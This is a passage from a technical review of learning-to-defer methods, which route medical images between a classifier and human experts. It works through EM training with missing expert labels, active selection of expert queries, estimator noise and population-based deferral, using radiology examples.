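On MiceBone, EM scored about four points higher with some of the experts' answers missing than the common algorithm did with all of them. On Chaoyang, EM also scored higher with 30% and 50% of the answers missing. More data shouldn't hurt, so these results need an explanation.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the improvement with missing predictions mainly to annotators whose accuracy differs between the training and test images. With complete data, a naive system favors the annotator with the best training accuracy, who scores 84.45% on the test images. With 70% of predictions missing, another annotator happens to have the best training accuracy and scores 85.29% there. The 0.84-point difference could account for part of the naive baseline's improvement but is too small to explain EM's four-point improvement.

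The algorithms also differ, because only the runs with missing answers train expert models and use softened estimates. This may keep the gate from fitting quirks of the training data. If so, the complete-answer result isn't an upper bound for EM, and training the expert models might help even when no answers are missing. The table also doesn't show the spread over repeated runs, so differences of a point or less could be chance.

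EM's advantage also depends on batch size. The system enforces the workload limits separately within each batch of training images. On Chaoyang with 30% of expert predictions missing, EM scored 90.50 with batches of 100 images but 87.60 with batches of 20, barely above the naive baseline. With half the predictions missing, it scored 87.16 with batches of 20, below the baseline.

### Seventy per cent missing is still a lot of labels

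CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images. When 70% of the predictions are missing, each expert has labelled about 15,000 images, or 750 per superclass, compared with six per superclass in the experiment of Hemmer and colleagues. At 30 seconds an image, this would take each expert 125 hours instead of one.

It is unclear how EM would compare with the baselines if experts gave far fewer answers, because the trends differ between datasets. As the share of missing answers rose from 30% to 70%, EM's lead over the best baseline grew from 0.5 to 3.5 points on CIFAR-100, where the annotators were synthetic. With real annotators, the lead shrank from 3.0 to 1.3 points on Chaoyang with two pathologists and from 1.6 to 0.6 on MiceBone.

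Random deletion also makes the problem easier, because the remaining answers are a fair sample of each expert's work. In a real archive, predictions are missing for a reason. Suppose a department sends its hard X-rays to a senior radiologist, who gets 85% of them right, and its easy ones to a junior colleague, who gets 90% right. The senior would get 98% of the easy X-rays right, but the archive contains no such readings. If the difficulty is visible in the image, an expert model may be able to learn that the two radiologists read different kinds of X-ray. If the department sorted the X-rays by medical history, which the image doesn't show, the senior will look less accurate than the junior.

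Two of the datasets had natural gaps that could have tested this. MiceBone has 79 annotators, but only eight labelled every image, and Nguyen and colleagues used those eight. For the NIH X-rays, they used one of the 22 radiologists, noting that the small overlap makes it hard to form a test set. Scoring a decision to defer requires knowing what the chosen expert would have answered, so natural gaps hinder evaluation as well as training.

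Training time is another limit, because every expert needs a separate model. EM took 3.8 hours on a GPU for two Chaoyang pathologists and 12.8 hours for eight MiceBone annotators. The FixMatch baseline took 7.6 and 29.7 hours, so EM is faster, but training models for hundreds of experts would be impractical with either. Nguyen and colleagues also warn in their slides that experts may lose skills if the system sends them only one type of case.

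### Earlier models with the true label hidden

EM has long been used in problems with several annotators, but usually when the annotators' answers are known and the true label is hidden. Rodrigues and Pereira (2018), in *Deep Learning from Crowds*, trace this approach to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 used EM to estimate error rates from conflicting responses to medical questions. In 2010, Raykar and colleagues extended it to train a classifier at the same time. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025) describes another branch, which treats the annotators' reliabilities as the hidden quantity instead.

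These models estimate each annotator's overall accuracy or confusion matrix, a table of how often the annotator gives each answer for each true label. Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling Multiple Annotator Expertise in the Semi-Supervised Learning Scenario*, let reliability depend on the input as well, so an annotator can be good at sharp images and poor at blurred ones. Some of the annotators' answers were missing, as in a hospital archive. On 220 ultrasound sequences of the heart, labelled by five cardiologists, the model was more accurate on average than majority voting and three other kinds of baseline.

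A model that estimates the true label from several annotators' answers can leave out the missing ones and multiply together the evidence from the rest. A deferral system has to account for the missing answers, because it must determine whether an expert who didn't label a case would have been a better choice than the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the missing answers as hidden variables and the true label as known data.

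### Training without clean ground truth

The ground truth itself may be missing. A hospital might have several radiologists' opinions on each X-ray but no laboratory test to confirm the diagnosis. The simplest substitute is the majority vote, but it is sometimes wrong and overstates the experts' accuracy.

Suppose three radiologists each read 80% of X-rays correctly and make independent errors. Their majority vote is then right on 89.6%, so about one label in ten is wrong. Each radiologist agrees with the majority on 84%, because their own vote counts towards it. If the errors aren't independent, for example because all three miss the same faint opacities, the majority vote is wrong on those images and every radiologist appears to be right.

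Rodrigues and Pereira measured how much noisy votes lower a network's accuracy, using 1,000 photographs of landscapes and city scenes. Online workers had labelled each photograph about 2.5 times, with an average accuracy of 69.2%. The table gives the accuracy of networks trained in different ways.

| Training labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 76.7% |
| Dawid and Skene's estimates, made before training | 80.8% |
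| EM, estimating labels and training the network together | 82.7% |
| A network layer that learns each worker's biases | 83.2% |
| True labels | 90.0% |

Estimating the workers' reliability closed about half of the gap between majority voting and true labels. Estimating it during training worked better than estimating it beforehand, and *REALM* (2026) reports the same for language models fine-tuned on noisy annotations.

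In *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) train a deferral system on consensus labels. They first train a classifier on the annotators' majority vote. CROWDLAB, an existing method for combining annotations, then merges the annotators' votes with the classifier's predictions to produce a consensus label and a quality score for each image. They train the deferral system only on images that score above 0.5.

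Besides using the classifier alone or deferring to one expert, the gate in this system can combine the classifier's prediction with one expert's answer. With M experts there are 2M + 1 options. Training minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{o} g_o(x_i)\,\ell_o(x_i,\hat y_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_{\text{AI}}(x_i)\ge\varepsilon$$

where ŷ is the consensus label, ℓ<sub>o</sub> is the loss of option o, and ε is the smallest share of cases that the classifier must handle alone. The experts usually beat the classifier, so without this limit the gate would hardly ever leave the classifier to decide alone. A penalty that grows during training enforces the limit.

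Zhang and colleagues compared the system with five others on seven benchmarks, averaging three runs and again measuring the area under the coverage–accuracy curve. It scored highest on all seven. On CIFAR-100 with three synthetic experts it scored 88.88, against 81.17 for the next best, and on the other benchmarks it led by 0.9 to 2.8 points. On the NIH X-rays it scored 91.53, while a random split between the best expert and the classifier would average about 89.7.

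These results give little evidence of how well the consensus labels replace the truth. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of experts and removed the options to defer or combine, but they report no comparison with the same system trained on clean labels or on the plain majority vote. The system's lead may come largely from its ability to combine answers, which most of the competing systems lack. On Chaoyang, MiceBone and the NIH X-rays, the test labels are also the experts' majority vote, so an error shared by most of the experts would count as correct.

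The three NIH experts, with accuracies of 89%, 94% and 80%, are probably not individual people either. None of the 22 radiologists read all the images, so each "expert" must combine labels from several radiologists. A gate trained on such data learns which column of labels to trust, but that wouldn't tell a hospital which radiologist to consult.

This method also requires every expert to label every training image, so it doesn't save expert time. A hospital with an incomplete table and no ground truth would have to combine approaches, perhaps by estimating the true labels with a model like Yan and colleagues' and then training with EM. But it can't do this with one opinion per X-ray, because aggregation needs several labels per image, as *REALM* points out. Zhang and colleagues also note that a single noisy label may not be enough to identify the pattern of errors.

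Whichever method it uses, the hospital needs some X-rays with an independent diagnosis, from a laboratory test or later follow-up, to check whether the system works. With 300 such X-rays, it could measure an accuracy of 90% with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points.

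## Choosing which expert predictions to pay for

So far the hospital has used whatever readings it had, or asked the radiologist to read a class-balanced random sample of images. It could instead choose the images whose readings would improve the system most.

Unlike in ordinary active learning, the hospital already has the true labels and pays only for the radiologist's predictions. The classifier's uncertainty about an image is therefore not enough reason to pay for a reading.

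Paying a radiologist to read an X-ray is worthwhile if the reading could change whether the classifier or the radiologist handles X-rays of that kind. Suppose the classifier is right on 97% of one kind of X-ray, and the radiologist's accuracy on them is between 85% and 95%. More readings would narrow that range, but the classifier should keep these X-rays anyway. If the classifier is right on 80% of another kind, and the radiologist's accuracy could be anywhere from 65% to 90%, a few readings could change the decision.

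### Narrowing down where the radiologist errs

Charusaie and colleagues designed an algorithm called Disagreement on Disagreements (DoD). The second "disagreement" in the name is between the expert and the ground truth, and the first is between models that try to predict it. Each of these error models marks every image as one that the radiologist would read correctly or incorrectly. The algorithm works as follows:

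1. Start with a whole family of error models.
2. Draw k images at random from those on which the surviving models disagree, and ask the radiologist about them.
3. Discard every model that an answer contradicts, and go back to step 2 for a set number of rounds.
4. Use a surviving model to fill in the radiologist's errors on all images, and train the classifier and the rejector together on the result.

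The radiologist never sees an image on which all surviving models agree, because the earlier answers already settle it.

Suppose that software scores the sharpness of each X-ray from 0 to 1, that the scores spread evenly over this range, and that the radiologist misreads every image below some threshold and no image above it. The threshold is 0.37, but the hospital doesn't know this. Each error model is then one possible threshold. With k = 3, the first three rounds might go like this:

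| Round | Sharpness of the images | Radiologist | Threshold lies between | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.83 | wrong, right, right | 0.21 and 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.26, 0.33, 0.41 | wrong, wrong, right | 0.33 and 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.34, 0.36, 0.39 | wrong, wrong, right | 0.36 and 0.39 | 0.03 |

After nine answers, any threshold still consistent with them misjudges the radiologist on at most 3% of images. If the nine images had been drawn at random from the whole archive, the gap between the remaining possible thresholds would be about 0.20 wide on average. To narrow the gap to 0.01, the hospital needs answers on about 200 randomly drawn images, but only about ten if it draws each new image from the gap left by the previous answers.

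In step 4, the hospital might pick the surviving threshold 0.38. It then looks for a classifier and a rejector that make no mistakes according to this threshold. The rejector may defer only images above 0.38, and the classifier has to be right on every image that isn't deferred. The classifier can be wrong on deferred images, so even a weak one can specialise, as in joint training. Each image on which the error model is wrong about the radiologist adds at most one mistake to the system.

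Charusaie and colleagues also considered a more direct method, which tracks pairs of classifiers and rejectors instead of error models. Before the radiologist has read anything, the hospital can use the ground truth to discard any pair whose classifier is wrong on an image that its rejector keeps. The hospital then asks the radiologist to read images that some of the remaining rejectors defer and others keep.

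This works if only one perfect pair exists. But suppose the classifier and the radiologist are both right on all X-rays with a support device. Then a rejector that defers these X-rays and one that keeps them can both be perfect. The radiologist's answers can't rule out either one, so the method keeps querying the radiologist on the same X-rays. The appendix illustrates this with a two-image example, but it defines the expert as wrong on the image in question, and the example works only if the expert is right on it.

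DoD avoids this problem, but it chooses images without using the classifier, so it can still waste answers. If the classifier is right on every image with a sharpness between 0.2 and 0.6, the hospital doesn't need to know where in that range the radiologist's threshold lies, but DoD would still use most of its answers to locate it.

### How many answers DoD saves

The guarantee for DoD rests on two assumptions. First, some classifier and rejector in the chosen families make no errors as a system. Second, the radiologist's errors are a fixed function of the image, and the family of error models contains this function.

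Under these assumptions, the number of expert answers needed to bring the system's error below ε grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Charusaie and colleagues compare this with their earlier result for randomly chosen images, where the number grows with 1/ε². But the earlier result doesn't assume that a perfect system exists. When one does, random labelling needs only about 1/ε labels, a rate they cite elsewhere in the paper. The table leaves out all constants.

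| Choice of images | Growth in expert answers | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, no perfect fit assumed | ln(1/ε)/ε² | 46,000 |
| Random, perfect fit assumed | ln(1/ε)/ε | 460 |
| DoD, perfect fit assumed | ln(1/ε) | 5 |

DoD's advantage is 10,000-fold in the first comparison and 100-fold in the second, so much of the larger figure comes from the assumption rather than the choice of images.

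Even 100 is too favourable to DoD, because its formula has further factors. These include the complexity of the family of error models and the disagreement coefficient, which measures how large a region the models still disagree on when all of them are close to the truth. For a single threshold this coefficient is 2. With 95% confidence and the unknown constants set to 1, the full formulas give about 48 answers for DoD and 760 for random labelling. The ratio is about 16, close to the 20 in the sharpness example.

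The coefficient can be much larger for a good radiologist with a rare blind spot. Suppose the radiologist misreads only X-rays within a narrow window of sharpness that contains 2% of the archive. Every answer is correct until a query falls inside the window, which takes about 50 queries on average. Until then, the surviving models disagree almost everywhere, so DoD finds the blind spot no faster than random labelling.

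DoD also needs ground-truth labels for on the order of ln(1/ε)/ε² images, or about 46,000 at ε = 0.01, ignoring constants. The proof works out its constants only for ε below about 0.00000007, so the theorem describes how the required numbers grow as ε shrinks, but a hospital can't use it to decide how many images to collect.

The second assumption is more of a problem when the expert is a person. Suppose the radiologist follows the sharpness rule on 95% of images and deviates from it at random on the rest. A single deviating answer makes DoD permanently discard the true threshold, and ten answers have a 40% chance of including at least one. Someone with answers for 200 randomly chosen images can instead pick the threshold that fits most of them. Charusaie and colleagues believe their results can be extended to experts and systems that don't fit perfectly, but they leave this, and a practical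 version of the algorithm, to future work.

Charusaie and colleagues' only experiment with DoD meets both assumptions by construction. Each example is a number x between 0 and 1. The true label is always 1 above x = 0.3 and a coin flip below it. The simulated expert is always right below 0.3, where no classifier can do better than chance, and always wrong above it. Classifiers and rejectors each come from a set of 100 random cut-off points. Averaged over 1,000 random training sets, DoD needed fewer expert answers than staged or joint training to reach a similar error. The paper plots the errors without stating them, so the size of the reduction is unclear. The experiment did not test DoD on images or with an expert whose mistakes are unpredictable.

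### Asking one expert per image

With several experts, the hospital also has to choose which one to ask. DeSalvo and colleagues study this problem for two-stage training, in which a trained classifier counts as one of the experts and a router learns which expert should handle each case. They adapted importance-weighted active learning, a 2009 method that selects the labels to request at random, with carefully chosen probabilities.

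Choosing images at random has an advantage over always asking about the most informative ones, because the hospital can later correct for querying some kinds of images more often than others. Suppose 10% of X-rays are hard, and the radiologist reads 60% of the hard ones and 95% of the easy ones correctly, or 91.5% overall. If the hospital uses half its queries on hard X-rays, the radiologist reads only 77.5% of the queried images correctly. Weighting each answer by one over the probability that the hospital queried that image restores the average of 91.5%.

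The router's surrogate loss makes it possible to buy answers one at a time. Each routing rule r gives every expert a share, as in Mozannar and Sontag's softmax, and the loss for one image is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n_e}\mathbf 1[m_k=y]\;\ell(r,x,k),\qquad \ell(r,x,k)=-\log s_k(x)$$

where n<sub>e</sub> is the number of experts, m<sub>k</sub> is expert k's answer and s<sub>k</sub> is the share that the rule gives to expert k. Standard training needs every term. But each term contains only one expert's answer, so an algorithm can buy a single term and estimate the sum from it.

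For each image, the algorithm of DeSalvo and colleagues picks one expert k, with the same probability q for every expert, and then asks that expert for a prediction with probability p. The value of p is the largest difference in loss for expert k between any two routing rules that still fit the data, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If all these rules give the expert nearly the same share, the prediction can't do much to separate them, and the algorithm usually doesn't pay for it. The hospital can compute p before it buys any predictions.

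### One round with three experts

Suppose the three experts are the classifier, radiologist A and radiologist B. For the next X-ray, the surviving routing rules have the following losses:

| | Classifier | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest loss among surviving rules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Largest loss | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| p (difference) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| q | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
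| Chance of buying this answer, qp | 3.3% | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| Weight if bought, 1/(qp) | 30 | 7.5 | 12 |

The chances add up to 25%, so three times out of four the algorithm moves on to the next X-ray without asking anyone. Suppose it picks A and then, with a 40% chance, buys A's prediction. If A reads the X-ray correctly, the image enters the training data with a weight of 7.5, which favours rules that give A a large share on images like this one. If A is wrong, the term is zero, so the purchase leaves the estimated loss unchanged.

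The estimate is still right on average, because a correct reading by A has a 13.3% chance of entering it and a weight of 7.5, which multiply to 1.

The classifier's weight of 30 is large, but the losses of two surviving rules for the classifier differ by at most 0.10, so one answer can shift the comparison between them by at most 30 × 0.10 = 3. The limit is also 3 for A (7.5 × 0.40) and for B. Choosing p in this way prevents any single answer from dominating the comparison.

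After each round, the algorithm discards every rule whose estimated loss exceeds the lowest by more than a margin Δ. It then picks the best rule and moves on to the next image. This is easy with language models, but a radiologist would have to wait for a new calculation after every X-ray, so a hospital would probably fix the probabilities for a batch of images. The hospital could also include the classifier's term every time and draw only between the two radiologists, since the classifier's answers cost almost nothing.

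### What the guarantees require

DeSalvo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the best routing rule always survives, and that the final rule's average surrogate loss exceeds the best possible one by at most 2Δ. After t images,

$$\Delta=(n_e+1)\sqrt{\frac{8}{t}\,\ln\frac{2t(t+1)|\mathcal R|^2}{\delta}}$$

where |R| is the number of routing rules and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With three experts, 2,048 rules and δ = 5%, Δ is still 0.36 after 40,000 images. The guarantee then allows an excess of 0.72 for a loss that only runs from 0 to 1, so it is of little use for an archive of this size.

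They also bound the expected number of answers that the algorithm buys over T images:

$$4\theta K\Big(E^{*}T+O\big((n_e+1)\sqrt{T\ln(|\mathcal R|T/\delta)}\big)\Big)$$

Here θ is a version of the disagreement coefficient, and E* is the smallest average surrogate loss that any rule achieves. K measures how much the experts' pattern of right and wrong answers can distort the apparent difference between two rules. To keep K finite, DeSalvo and colleagues assume that for each example, at least one expert is right. If every expert is wrong on an image, all terms of the loss are zero, so the image can't be used to tell a good rule from a bad one. They suggest adding more varied experts until the assumption holds, but that doesn't help when an opacity is too faint for any radiologist to see.

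If E* is zero, the number of answers bought grows with the square root of T, or only logarithmically under a sharper analysis in the appendix. Standard training requires buying n<sub>e</sub>T answers.

However, E* can be zero only if exactly one expert is right on each example. If two are right, the loss has two terms whose shares can't add up to more than 1, so it is at least −2 ln 0.5 = 1.39 before scaling. If two radiologists are each right on 90% of X-rays and their errors are independent, both are right on 81%. E* is then well above zero, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of images, as it does for standard training.

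### What "below 40%" is measured against

DeSalvo and colleagues report that their method matches the accuracy of standard training "while reducing expert queries to below 40%". They tested it on ten public datasets, mostly tables of numerical features, and repeated each test five times. Each dataset had one simulated expert per class that was always right on that class and guessed at random on all others, so at least one expert was right on every example.

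Standard training collects every expert's answer on every example, and the 40% is a share of that total. The new method never asks more than one expert per example. That limit alone reduces the share to 50% with two experts and to 3.8% with 26.

| Datasets | Experts | Share if the method asked one expert about every example | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| cod-rna, covtype, HIGGS, phishing, shuttle, skin | 2 | 50% | generally 35–40% |
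| connect-4, dna | 3 | 33.3% | below 30% |
| pendigits | 10 | 10% | below 30% |
| letter | 26 | 3.8% | below 30% |

Choosing when to ask therefore contributes much less than the headline suggests. On the two-class datasets, the method asked for an expert prediction on 70% to 80% of examples. Since p sets how often it asks, the surviving rules must have differed by an average of 0.7 to 0.8 of the whole scale, so the algorithm can't have narrowed them down much for most of the run. For *pendigits* and *letter*, the limit of one query keeps the share below 30%, whatever p is.

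In an earlier version of the paper, DeSalvo and colleagues described the results for datasets with more than two classes as less favourable than the others. After they corrected the cost of standard training in the same way, to include every expert, they described these results as more favourable.

A natural baseline would pick one expert at random for each example, always buy that expert's prediction, and weight it by the number of experts. It would not need to calculate p or eliminate rules. DeSalvo and colleagues compare their method only with buying every prediction, so this baseline might also have matched the standard accuracy.

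They show accuracies only as curves and describe them as comparable to those of standard training. The results varied very little between trials on the two-class datasets and more on *letter*. They tested only the two-stage method, not the single-stage version, which trains the classifier at the same time and has similar guarantees.

The routing rules may also have made the task easier. For each dataset, DeSalvo and colleagues prepared 2,048 or 4,096 logistic regression models, each trained on 30 to 500 examples, and the algorithm had to choose among them. They don't state what these models learned to predict. Because expert k is perfect on class k, a model that predicts the class also routes well, and it can be trained on the true labels without any expert predictions. A hospital couldn't train a router this way, because the true diagnosis doesn't show which radiologist would have recognised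 it.

### Noise from weighting the answers

Weighting the answers gives the right estimate on average, but the estimate can vary a lot. Suppose the hospital asks one of three experts at random about each of 1,000 X-rays, and one of the experts never makes a mistake. That expert should receive about 333 X-rays. If chance raises the number to 350, the weighted estimate of the expert's accuracy is 350 × 3/1,000 = 105%. The standard error is 4.5 percentage points, even though the expert is always correct.

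Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, give a formula for this noise. With costs that count only errors, the variance of the estimated error rate after n images is

$$\frac1n\left[\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}{\rho}+\Big(\frac1\rho-1\Big)\big(1-\mathbb E[Z]\big)^2\right]$$

where Z is 1 if the expert is wrong and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the chance of buying an answer. The second term comes entirely from the random number of purchases. For an expert who is right on 90% of images, with ρ = 1/3 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 4.3 points. Simply taking the share of correct answers among the 333 or so that the hospital bought gives 1.6 points. Matching that precision with the weighted estimate would take seven times as many images.

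If the chance of buying varies between images, the hospital can't use the plain share, but it can divide by the total weight of the answers it bought instead of the number of images. This removes most of the noise caused by variation in the number of purchases. The method of DeSalvo and colleagues already has some protection against noise, because p limits how far one answer can shift the comparison between two rules, but they don't report how much noise remains.

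Montreuil and colleagues derived the formula for a different purchasing problem. Their system decides which expert should handle a case and which additional information to buy for that expert, such as retrieved text or further details of a card payment. In what they call limited training, each training record includes only some of this paid information, but it always includes the true label and the prediction each expert made without the paid information. Limited training therefore reduces spending on information but does not reduce the number of expert predictions needed.

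The method can even increase the number of predictions, because every expert makes a new one each time the system buys a source of information for a record. This costs little in the experiments, where the experts are language models and other trained models. If the experts were three radiologists, each would have to read the X-ray again whenever the hospital bought a patient's history.

Their remedy for the noise may still be useful to a hospital. They pick a reference expert whose errors are known on every record, and estimate another expert's error rate separately for the records the reference gets right and those it gets wrong. They then combine the two rates, using all records to estimate how often the reference is wrong. A hospital's classifier could be the reference, because the hospital can check it at no cost on every image outside its training set.

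Suppose the classifier is wrong on 20% of such images, and the radiologist is wrong on 60% of those and on 10% of the rest. The hospital has 1,000 images and buys a reading of each with a probability of 1/4. The standard error of the radiologist's estimated error rate is then

- 5.1 points with the weighted estimate;
- 2.5 points with the plain share of errors among the bought readings;
- 2.3 points with the classifier as a reference.

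Most of the improvement comes from removing the noise in the number of purchases. The reference adds little here because the classifier's errors explain only a quarter of the variance in the radiologist's errors. In a simulation by Montreuil and colleagues with the same purchase probability, an informative reference reduced the variance of the estimate by 47.5% compared with the plain average. By their formula, that reference must have explained almost two thirds of the variance, rather than the quarter explained here. An uninformative reference brought no comparable gain.

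They also tested two ways to allocate a fixed number of purchases. One system bought all four sources for a few records, and the other bought fewer sources per record for more records. The tests used FEVER, which is a collection of claims to check against text, and a set of card payments that may be fraudulent. Spreading the purchases over more records gave a lower average cost, counting errors and fees, at all nine budgets on FEVER and at eight of nine on the payment data. With 8,000 purchases on the payment data, the costs were 0.256 and 0.263.

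This somewhat supports asking one radiologist about each of many X-rays instead of every radiologist about a few. But the additional records in these experiments also came with free predictions from every expert, so a hospital should expect a smaller benefit.

### Buying answers while the system is in use

A hospital could also skip the separate training phase and learn about the radiologist from real cases. In *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints*, Reid, Sühr and colleagues (2024) study a fixed, pre-trained model that receives cases one at a time, when experts are scarce and the mix of cases may change. DeSalvo and colleagues describe this work as treating deferral to a single expert as a contextual bandit problem with two options. The algorithm uses each case's features to choose either the model or the expert, and it learns from the results. A budget limits the total spending,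 for example to 1,000 consultations over 10,000 cases.

The hospital then pays for a reading only when it uses that reading for a patient. However, early patients may receive worse decisions while the algorithm is still learning. Researchers judge such algorithms by regret, the total reward lost compared with the best fixed policy.

DeSalvo and colleagues object that low regret doesn't guarantee a good final router. A bandit algorithm can achieve low regret by repeatedly choosing the option that already looks best, without ever collecting the varied answers a router needs. This is a serious drawback if the hospital wants to train a system once, then leave it unchanged. It matters less if the system keeps learning, as in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, where the pool of experts can also change.

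Their other objection is that Reid and colleagues assume a generalised linear model of performance, in which an expert's chance of being right depends on a single weighted sum of the case's features. The fraud analysts simulated by Alves and colleagues fit this model, but a radiologist who is good at very sharp and very blurred X-rays and poor at those in between doesn't, unless someone adds a suitable feature by hand.

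A system that learns in use also determines which expert predictions it collects. If the radiologist happens to misread three early X-rays without a support device, the system may leave all later X-rays of that kind to the classifier and never collect the readings that could correct its low estimate of the radiologist. To avoid this, it has to spend part of its budget consulting the radiologist on cases it would otherwise leave to the classifier.

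## Learning from many experts so that a new one needs few labels

The methods of Hemmer and colleagues and of Nguyen and colleagues both need a separate model of each radiologist. When a new radiologist joins, these methods have to learn that person's model almost from scratch, even though the hospital may have thousands of readings by other radiologists.

Those readings are useful because radiologists have had similar training, and many of them probably find the same images hard. A model trained on many radiologists' readings can learn how they usually differ. For a new radiologist, it then needs only a context set, which is a small number of X-rays with that radiologist's answers and the true labels.

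### Placing a newcomer among known colleagues

Suppose the hospital's earlier radiologists fall into two equally common types. The first type is right on 95% of X-rays with a support device and 70% of those without one, and the second type is the reverse. A newcomer reads ten X-rays, five of each kind, and gets all five with a device right but only three of the others. The probability of these answers is

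- 0.95<sup>5</sup> × 0.7<sup>3</sup> × 0.3<sup>2</sup> = 0.0239 for the first type;
- 0.7<sup>5</sup> × 0.95<sup>3</sup> × 0.05<sup>2</sup> = 0.00036 for the second.

After five minutes of reading at 30 seconds an image, the newcomer therefore has a 98.5% probability of belonging to the first type. Without the colleagues' records, the hospital would have only five answers from which to estimate the newcomer's accuracy on X-rays without a device, and the standard error would be about 20 percentage points.

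This works only if the newcomer belongs to one of the two types. A radiologist who is right on 70% of each kind of X-ray would still be assigned to one type, and the hospital would then overestimate that person's accuracy by 25 percentage points on half of the X-rays.

### One deferral score for every expert

Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, built a deferral system on this idea, called L2D-Pop. They treat each expert e as a random draw from a fixed population. The classifier is the same for everyone, but the deferral score g<sub>⊥</sub> depends on the image x and on a vector ψ<sub>e</sub> that describes the expert. The training loss adds up Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate over the experts who answered the image:

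$$\sum_{e}\Big[-\log s_y(x,\psi_e)\;-\;\mathbf 1[m_e=y]\,\log s_\perp(x,\psi_e)\Big]$$

Here m<sub>e</sub> is expert e's answer. The shares s come from a softmax over the label scores, which don't depend on the expert, and the deferral score, which does. At the minimum of the loss, the scores satisfy

$$g_\perp(x,\psi_e)-g_k(x)=\ln\frac{P(m_e=y\mid x)}{P(y=k\mid x)}$$

for every label k. Suppose the most likely label for an X-ray has a probability of 0.80. If the radiologist on duty is right on 90% of such images, the difference is ln(0.90/0.80) = 0.12 and the system defers. If a colleague who is right on 70% takes over, the difference becomes −0.13 and the classifier keeps the image. Only the deferral score has to change between the two radiologists, so a new one doesn't require retraining.

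The vector ψ<sub>e</sub> could simply hold facts from a staff file, such as years in practice and certificates, and the newcomer would then not have to read anything. Tailor and colleagues suggest this, but their experiments compute the description from a context set. For each of the B images in the set, a network γ turns the image's features, the true label and the expert's answer into a vector of 128 numbers, and the description is the average:

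$$\psi_e=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\gamma(x_b,y_b,m_b)$$

The order of the images doesn't matter. The encoder γ is trained together with the rest of the system, so it learns to keep the information that helps predict when an expert will be right.

A plain average gives every past answer the same weight. Tailor and colleagues therefore also tested cross-attention, which gives more weight to context images that resemble the current one. Suppose a new expert was right on nine of ten X-rays with a support device and six of ten without one, or 75% overall. If attention puts 90% of the weight on X-rays of the same kind as the new one, the expert's estimated accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 87% for an X-ray with a device and 63% for one without. The real mechanism averages learned vectors instead of scores, but the effect is similar.

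Attention matters most when an expert's skill depends on something the labels don't record. A plain average can still track accuracy for each label, because answers on different labels can affect different parts of the vector. Tailor and colleagues tested attention on CIFAR-100 with experts who were reliable on particular subclasses, while the context set contained only the 20 superclass labels. With 100 context images per expert, attention did better than the plain average and beat the fine-tuning variant by a larger margin.

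That variant has no encoder. It first trains a system for the average expert, replacing 1[m = y] with the fraction of experts who got an image right. When a new expert arrives, it updates only the final layers, using one to 20 gradient steps on the context set. On CIFAR-100, this took 248 seconds for 5,000 test images, compared with 15 seconds for the encoder with attention. But the test appears to have switched experts after every eight images, so each adaptation took only about 0.4 seconds, a delay that a hospital adapting the system once per shift would not notice.

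### Tests with experts the system had never seen

In a small simulation, Tailor and colleagues used three experts who were right on 1%, 80% and 95% of cases, regardless of the type of case. The cases fell into three groups, and in one of them no classifier could predict the labels better than a coin flip. The best rule that ignores which expert is on duty always defers this group, which gives the experts' average accuracy of 58.7%. A system that recognises the expert can average 75% on the group by deferring it unless the worst expert is on duty. With context sets of 60 cases, L2D-Pop never deferred to the worst expert and deferred this whole group to the best one.

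The larger tests used photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions. Each synthetic expert was always right on a few classes. On the others, it was right with probability p, which Tailor and colleagues call the overlap, and guessed otherwise. They trained with ten experts, then replaced five with new ones for the evaluation.

| Data | Classes | Classes each expert always gets right | Context images | Context images per class |
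|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1 | 50 | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 5 | 50 | 1.2 |
| HAM10000 skin lesions | 7 | 1 | 140 | 20 |

The comparison system modelled only the average expert. L2D-Pop was clearly better when the overlap was 0.1, where the experts differ most, and the version with an encoder gained more than the fine-tuned one. The lead shrank as the overlap rose towards 0.95 and the experts became nearly identical. Tailor and colleagues plot the accuracies without listing them. Each result also combines the five familiar experts with the five new ones, so the accuracy for new experts alone is unknown.

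At an overlap of 0.1, an expert is right on roughly one CIFAR-10 image in four or five. L2D-Pop therefore had its largest lead with experts far less accurate than any radiologist a hospital would employ. The traffic-sign results are more encouraging for small context sets. If all signs were equally common, 50 random images would miss about 13 of the 43 kinds, so the system must have worked despite large gaps in its data on each expert.

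When Tailor and colleagues capped the share of cases that could go to the expert, the encoder version was competitive with the average-expert system on traffic signs and skin lesions only at the lowest overlap. The fine-tuned version was competitive across a wider range of settings.

Tailor and colleagues also tested what happens when a new expert has no context set. On CIFAR-10, the encoder version then kept nearly 99% of images for the classifier. They consider this safe because nothing is known about the expert, but it is safe only if the classifier is good. If a hospital's radiologists usually beat its classifier, the hospital would do better to fall back on a system for the average radiologist, which Tailor and colleagues also propose.

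### The labels come from the colleagues

The new expert needs to supply only 50 predictions because ten other experts have already supplied many more. Tailor and colleagues set aside a tenth of CIFAR-10's training images for validation, and each of their ten synthetic experts labelled the remaining 45,000. That makes 450,000 predictions, or 3,750 hours of work at 30 seconds each. Simulated predictions are free, but a hospital collecting as many would need ten radiologists for more than nine working weeks each.

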